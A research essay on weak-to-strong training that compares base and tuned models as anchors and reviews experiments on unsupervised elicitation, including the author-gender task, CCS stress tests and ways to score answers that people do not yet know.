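Suppose a base model assigns probability 0.6 to the true answer, and the raters, who are right 70% of the time, share a misconception about the question. Counting their opinion once lowers the probability to 0.39. A weak supervisor with the same misconception then gives the same wrong answer. If that answer was fully predictable from the raters' opinion, it adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 0.39. A student anchored to the tuned model would count the raters' opinion twice and lower the probability to 0.22, whereas one anchored to the base model would count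 it only once.

The overlap can also be harmless or even useful. Raters who mostly compared the tone and helpfulness of replies may have had little effect on the model's answers about arthritis. If the raters were doctors and the supervisors are not, the tuned anchor contains better evidence than the new labels.

Evidence for double counting is indirect. GPT-4o's labels on Alpaca worked only about as well as those from individual humans, so Wen and colleagues suggest that human training data may limit how well tuned models judge helpfulness. But equally accurate labels can contain different mistakes, so this result does not show that GPT-4o had learned its raters' errors.

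Shared preferences are easier to measure when the weak supervisor is a tuned model. Goel and colleagues had nine tuned models judge answers from many others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. An anchor similar to such a supervisor would tend to agree with it when it wrongly approves an answer.

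### The practical cost of a base model

A calibrated anchor can still be useless. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every yes-or-no answer and is right half the time has an ECE of zero, but as an anchor it only makes the student less confident. Zero-shot base models behaved much like this on Wen and colleagues' tasks, and the production trial of the EM posterior failed for a similar reason.

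Wen and colleagues also compared base models trained on their own ICM labels with chat models given a zero-shot prompt. Developers had already tuned the chat models extensively. Llama 2's chat models, for instance, had trained on nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million preference ratings. The base models did much better on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and Alpaca, but the comparison was unequal because they had trained on each task, while the chat models had only a prompt.

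The researchers then used a reward model trained on ICM labels to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. This assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure agreement with that model's standards. Still, the result suggests that a developer can get much of the benefit of tuning without adding new raters' opinions.

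Base models also have trouble with the format of a question. In Yao and colleagues' tests, one base model gave no answer letter on up to a tenth of the questions in some datasets. Reading the letters' probabilities directly avoids this problem. It is less clear that base models are more sensitive to wording than tuned models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions and found that paraphrasing accounted for a larger share of the total variation in the chat model's answers.

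However, that measure partly reflects confidence. Suppose a base model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on three paraphrases, and a chat model gives 1, 0 and 1. The paraphrasing accounts for about 3% of the variation in the base model's sampled answers and all of it in the chat model's. A base model near 0.5 may change its preferred answer after a slight rewording, but its probability moves little, so the anchor hardly changes. Larger changes to the prompt can move the probability much more, as GPT-3's results on TruthfulQA showed. Averaging a base model's probabilities over several reasonable prompts reduces this instability, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the prompts share.

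A developer therefore has good reason to start with a base anchor when the supervisors are ordinary people and the questions have a few fixed answers, provided the anchor's predictions are clearly better than chance. The case for a tuned anchor is stronger when the student must write long replies, or when the base model's probabilities stay near 0.5 under every prompt. A developer who chooses a tuned anchor then needs to correct its confidence. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning can significantly improve calibration after preference training. But fine-tuning on weak labels would calibrate the anchor to the supervisor's answers instead of the true ones.

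### A comparison nobody seems to have run

A brief search found no experiment that directly compares base and tuned anchors in weak-to-strong training. A researcher could run one using a model family with public base, SFT and final versions, by training copies of the base model on the same weak labels with a KL penalty towards a different version each time. At equal penalty weights, an overconfident anchor would have a stronger effect on the student, which would make the comparison unfair. To correct for this, the researcher could choose each weight so that the students end up equally far from the base model, or first use a few true labels to correct every anchor's confidence.

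To test for double counting, the researcher would also vary the supervisors. One group could resemble the raters who produced the tuned model's preference data, and another could be experts who make errors just as often but on different questions. If double counting matters, replacing the base anchor with the tuned one should hurt the student more with the first group than with the second.

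## Whether anchoring can help where people do not know the answer

Nearly every experiment described so far used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed those answers to score the student. But developers mainly want weak-to-strong training for work that people cannot check. An anchor can help there only if the model has learned something its supervisor does not know and that knowledge shows up in the answers the anchor uses.

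### What a zero-shot anchor can contain

Sometimes the supervisor does not know an answer that other people have written down. For example, a nurse may not know how two rare drugs interact, even though a pharmacology journal has described it. A zero-shot anchor can contain this answer, because learning what the journal says helps a model predict such text. It can also contain a popular mistake about the drugs, for the same reason.

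Other answers follow from published data, but nobody has worked them out. Twenty small trials of a drug might together reveal a side effect that no single trial could detect. A model trained on all twenty reports could in principle combine them, but the conclusion appears nowhere in the text it learned to predict. Its zero-shot probability may therefore stay near 0.5, even if a probe on its activations could find the answer. Anchoring to a probability near 0.5 does little good or harm, because the weak label still determines which answer the student rates as more likely.

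A model can also learn from something other than text. In reinforcement learning, a developer might run each program a model writes and reward the fast ones. The model could then learn to recognize fast designs that no programmer has described. If this training comes after pretraining, the base model lacks that knowledge, and anchoring to it pulls the student away from what the training taught. Anchoring to the newly trained model avoids this problem, but that model's answers may not reflect the knowledge either. The reward was for the programs it wrote, so its answer to "Is this design faster?" may not have changed.

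This distinction explains why Burns and colleagues worry about pretraining leakage, the student's earlier exposure to the test tasks. Knowledge beyond the human level may be latent, meaning the model learned it without seeing anyone state it, and they expect latent knowledge to be harder to draw out.

A zero-shot anchor is a prompted answer, so it may be especially likely to miss latent knowledge. Burns and colleagues prefer to study fine-tuning because they think a prompt encourages a model to predict human text, while fine-tuning encourages it to output its latent knowledge, however it acquired it. If they are right, keeping a fine-tuned model close to its zero-shot answers would partly defeat the purpose of fine-tuning.

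### Guessing who wrote a blog post

Wen and colleagues tested a task that people do badly, which is judging which of two blog posts is more likely to be by a man. Each pair had one post by a man and one by a woman, taken from the Blog Authorship Corpus, in which bloggers reported their own gender. The researchers wanted to know how much of this ability a pretrained model already had, not to improve such predictions.

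Five hired annotators, all native speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing, labelled 48 training pairs with 53.8% accuracy and 100 test pairs with 60% accuracy. The table compares them with Llama models fine-tuned on three sets of labels. One set came from Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that are coherent according to the model itself.

| Who made the predictions | Accuracy (%) |
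|---|---|
| Human annotators | 60 |
| Model trained on GPT-4o's labels | 77.0 |
| Model trained on ICM labels | 79.7 |
| Model trained on true labels | 80.5 |

With 100 test pairs, the standard error of the human score is about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap. Wen and colleagues also put the human labels in the model's prompt as examples, and accuracy was well below 80%. But they used only 48 examples, with labels barely more accurate than chance, so the result does not show what a student would learn from thousands of labels that were 70% accurate.

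The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn answers that its data implies but readers cannot see. A model probably learns to infer an author's gender during pretraining because this helps it predict later words, such as "my wife". It can learn this without anyone having written down which turns of phrase are more common among men.

A zero-shot prompt can elicit some of this knowledge. GPT-4o labelled the pairs without any examples, by majority vote over ten answers, and the student trained on its labels was still 17 points more accurate than the annotators. A developer with only the human labels would have benefited from anchoring a student to predictions like these. But GPT-4o is instruction-tuned, so a base model's zero-shot answers might not have been as good.

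The task is also easier than a question nobody can answer. Every blogger knew the answer for their own posts, and researchers have used the corpus since 2006, so some of its labels may have been in the pretraining data. The annotators were right slightly more often than not, so the model had no strong popular mistake to imitate. Blog posts are also short, which suits ICM. Anthropic notes that ICM does not work with long inputs because it needs many labelled examples in one prompt. Wen and colleagues later developed a variant that fine-tunes the model on some of the labels and uses the fine-tuned model to relabel the rest.

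The close match between ICM labels and true labels may also depend on the amount of data. Wen and colleagues, who report these results in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used about 2,000 training examples for their main datasets. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026) found that with about 30,000 examples, true labels improved a model more than unsupervised methods did, and suggests that longer fine-tuning teaches the model something new. Where nobody knows the answers, a developer has no true labels, so the model's existing knowledge limits what fine-tuning can achieve.

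### Image models that had never seen a label

In Burns and colleagues' experiment with image models, the two DINO students had seen no labels in pretraining, which rules out one kind of leakage. Both still became more accurate than AlexNet, the older classifier that labelled their training images. The larger student exceeded AlexNet's accuracy by 7.6 points and the smaller by 4.1, but the larger one had a lower performance gap recovered (PGR) because its ceiling was much higher.

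The DINO models had no zero-shot answers to anchor to, so the researchers could only limit the update, which they did by freezing the features. The experiment shows that a student can correct some of its supervisor's errors without an anchor on its answers. The researchers did not compare the probes with fully fine-tuned DINO models, however, so it is unclear whether freezing the features was responsible.

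A developer could construct something like a prior for such a model by grouping images with similar features, then using the weak labels only to name each group. Suppose one group contains 100 images of lemons. If AlexNet called 56 of them "lemon" and scattered the other 44 over many names, a majority vote would name the group correctly. But if it called 60 of them "orange", the vote would mislabel all 100.

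People shape a model's training data even when they don't label it. Lao (2026) points out in *Position* that photographers choose what to put in the centre of a picture, and the makers of a dataset choose which pictures to include. Even a web search for "cup" mostly returns cups with the handle on the right. DINO's accuracy on ImageNet drops when the training data include more pictures without one central object, so it depends on such choices. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiment had therefore probably learned from pictures that people had already arranged around recognizable objects. A model trained on raw measurements, such as readings from a chemical plant, might not have features that correspond as closely to the categories people care about.

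### Stress tests for methods without reliable labels

The author-gender and image tasks were also favourable because the model's features matched the distinction the researchers wanted. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* examines less favourable conditions. In many earlier tests, truth was the most salient feature of the data, the training sets were balanced, and every question had a definite answer. The paper tests several methods on datasets built to lack each of these properties, using Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

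The methods that used prompts scored a claim by the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false", which is the log-odds that a zero-shot anchor would use. Bootstrapping put the model's own labels in the prompt as examples, had it label the data again, and repeated this several times. The researchers used it instead of ICM because it needed less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

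Other methods trained linear probes. One of these, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), processes each claim twice, once followed by "true" and once by "false". Let a and b be the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions. CCS makes the sum of

(a + b − 1)² + min(a, b)²

over all the claims as small as possible. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is 0. A probe that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 per claim, and a perfect detector of truth has a loss of 0. But so does any other probe that confidently gives opposite answers to the two versions, such as one that detects whether a professor agrees with the claim.

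The researchers tested whether features more salient than truth would lower the methods' accuracy, using pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. They added a sentence to each prompt in which a professor gave the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In other versions, they added extra punctuation to one solution or changed its tense. The accuracy of most methods then changed by no more than 5 points for punctuation and 2 for tense. The professor's opinion was probably more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

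Naming the intended feature in the prompt did not reliably make the methods predict it. One dataset contained political statements with two uncorrelated labels, one for whether the statement was factually correct and one for whether it was left-wing. When the researchers asked about political leaning, every method's predictions matched the political labels better than the factual ones. This was still true when they asked about factual correctness, except for one group of combined probes. Similarly, when they asked which online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the explicitness labels.

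A developer looking for malicious code will usually have many safe examples and few malicious ones. The researchers therefore trained on sequences of ten computer commands, with 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences being safe. They measured the chance that a method would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one; guessing would score 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe sequences, only one method exceeded 0.75. That method was a probe trained on true labels for a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, so the mix of safe and malicious sequences did not affect it. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

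These scores may partly reflect how the researchers collected the commands. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could tell some safe sequences from malicious ones by their style. Imbalance was also not always harmful. On the mathematics problems, CCS did as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong, and significantly worse when all were right.

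A zero-shot anchor avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on a training set. The auxiliary confidence loss still has the problem, because in its original form it treats half of each batch as "yes". If 99% of the data are safe, a batch of 32 examples will usually contain no malicious ones, but the loss would still push the student to classify 16 of the 32 as malicious.

**Questions without a definite answer.** For the last test, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims scores in between. To measure this, they compared how much the scores varied within each group:

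relative confidence = ½ Var(M) / [ ½ Var(M) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (difference between the averages)² ],

where M stands for the scores on mathematics and P for those on politics. If the two averages are equal, with a variance of 4 for mathematics and 1 for politics, the result is 0.8. If both variances are 4, it is 0.5.

None of the methods that worked without task labels reached 0.6, although some were good at ranking right solutions above wrong ones. If the political and mathematical scores have equal averages, a value below 0.6 means that the political scores had more than two-thirds the variance of the mathematical ones. An anchor made from such scores would hold the student to political opinions about as firmly as to arithmetic. The researchers admit that the mixture was unrealistic, and CCS in particular seemed to separate the examples by source dataset.

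The researchers combined 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least one would detect truth. In some cases they gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy number task. A probe that scored 0.9 at ranking the easy examples got about 55 times the weight of one that scored 0.5. They also trained single probes on CCS and the easy labels at the same time. The probes that followed factual correctness on the political statements were all combined probes, but no combination was reliable across all the tests.

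The paper shows that a developer cannot assume that predictions made without reliable labels will be a safe anchor. On a real task without known answers, the developer would have no way to tell that the predictions were based on the wrong feature. The paper did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so it does not show how an anchored student would have performed.

### When popular belief is the most salient feature

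Even without a professor added to the questions that developers most want answered, a model may represent what people believe about them more prominently than what is true. This resembles the human simulator argument, except that the preference for human opinion is already in the anchor before any training on human labels. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* gives the same reason to doubt that its methods would bring out knowledge beyond the human level, since they may fail where people hold consistent, salient beliefs that are wrong.

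Suppose a developer has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and popular belief is right on 900 of them and wrong on the other 100. Given all the other labels, the model assigns each label a probability of 0.95 if the labels follow popular belief and 0.90 if they follow the truth. (These numbers are invented.) The log-probabilities sum to about −51 for popular belief and −105 for the truth, so a search for coherent labels would select the labels that follow popular belief. The developer can check labels only on questions whose answers people know, and both sets of labels are correct on those, so the check would not reveal the errors on the other 100.

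Training on easy questions with true labels has the same weakness. A probe trained to tell which of two numbers is larger could have learned either "true" or "what people would say is true", because people are right about such questions. The two lead to different answers only on the questions the developer cannot label.

If the weak labels also come from people, they match the anchor on the 100 false beliefs, and changing λ cannot help. If the labels come from better evidence, such as a new experiment, the anchor makes it harder for the model to learn them.

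A developer could check whether a model is repeating popular belief by asking it separately what most people believe and what is true. If the two sets of answers were almost identical on disputed questions, that would be a reason to loosen the anchor. It would not prove the answers wrong, because popular belief is often right.

### Scoring answers that nobody knows yet

To test whether an anchor helps where people do not know the answer, a researcher needs questions that are open when the student answers them and settled later. Such questions also prevent leakage, as long as their answers appear after the pretraining data end.

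Later outcomes are one source of answers. A researcher could ask students trained with and without an anchor how likely one treatment is to beat another in an unfinished trial, then compare their average squared errors once the results arrive. Suppose the anchor lowers this error from 0.21 to 0.18, and the difference between the two students' squared errors on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.25. With 400 independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0125, so the improvement of 0.03 would be clear. With 50 questions, the standard error is 0.035, and the improvement could easily be due to chance.

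The researcher should also record what experts expect before the results are known. If the experts are right on 400 of 500 questions, the student's answers to the other 100 show whether it knows more than the experts or only repeats their opinion. A student that always contradicted the experts would be right on all 100 of these questions but wrong on the other 400, so the researcher has to report the student's accuracy on both groups. The researcher also has to choose the questions before seeing any outcomes.

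Formal proof can settle questions in mathematics and some questions about software. The student predicts whether a statement is true, and someone later finds a proof or disproof that a program can check. No one has to trust the student's judgement or wait for events. But the check applies only to the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that it expresses the original question. The settled questions may also be easier than those that remain open, in which case the student's score on them will overstate its accuracy on the rest.

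A direct test can settle some questions. If a student predicts which of two new programs will run faster, the researcher can run both. Such tests work well for what a model learned through reinforcement learning, because the same kind of test can supply both the reward in training and the score afterward. The researcher should score the student on programs that were not used in training, including some that a human reviewer would misjudge.

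For many questions, no outcome, proof or test will settle the answer in time. Burns and colleagues suggest looking for properties that correct answers should have even when no one can label them. For example, the student should be able to disagree with a wrong label, and its answers should be consistent with one another. Checking consistency can give a lower limit on the error rate. If a student says both that A is better than B and that B is better than A, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. If 10% of such pairs of answers conflict, at least 5% of the answers in those pairs are wrong.

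Consistency cannot show that the remaining answers are right, because a widespread false belief can be perfectly consistent. Training for consistency does not necessarily help either. Burns and colleagues had their student models rephrase each question and added a penalty for answering the two versions differently, but found no improvement on the datasets they tried. They list estimating a student's errors without labels as an open problem.
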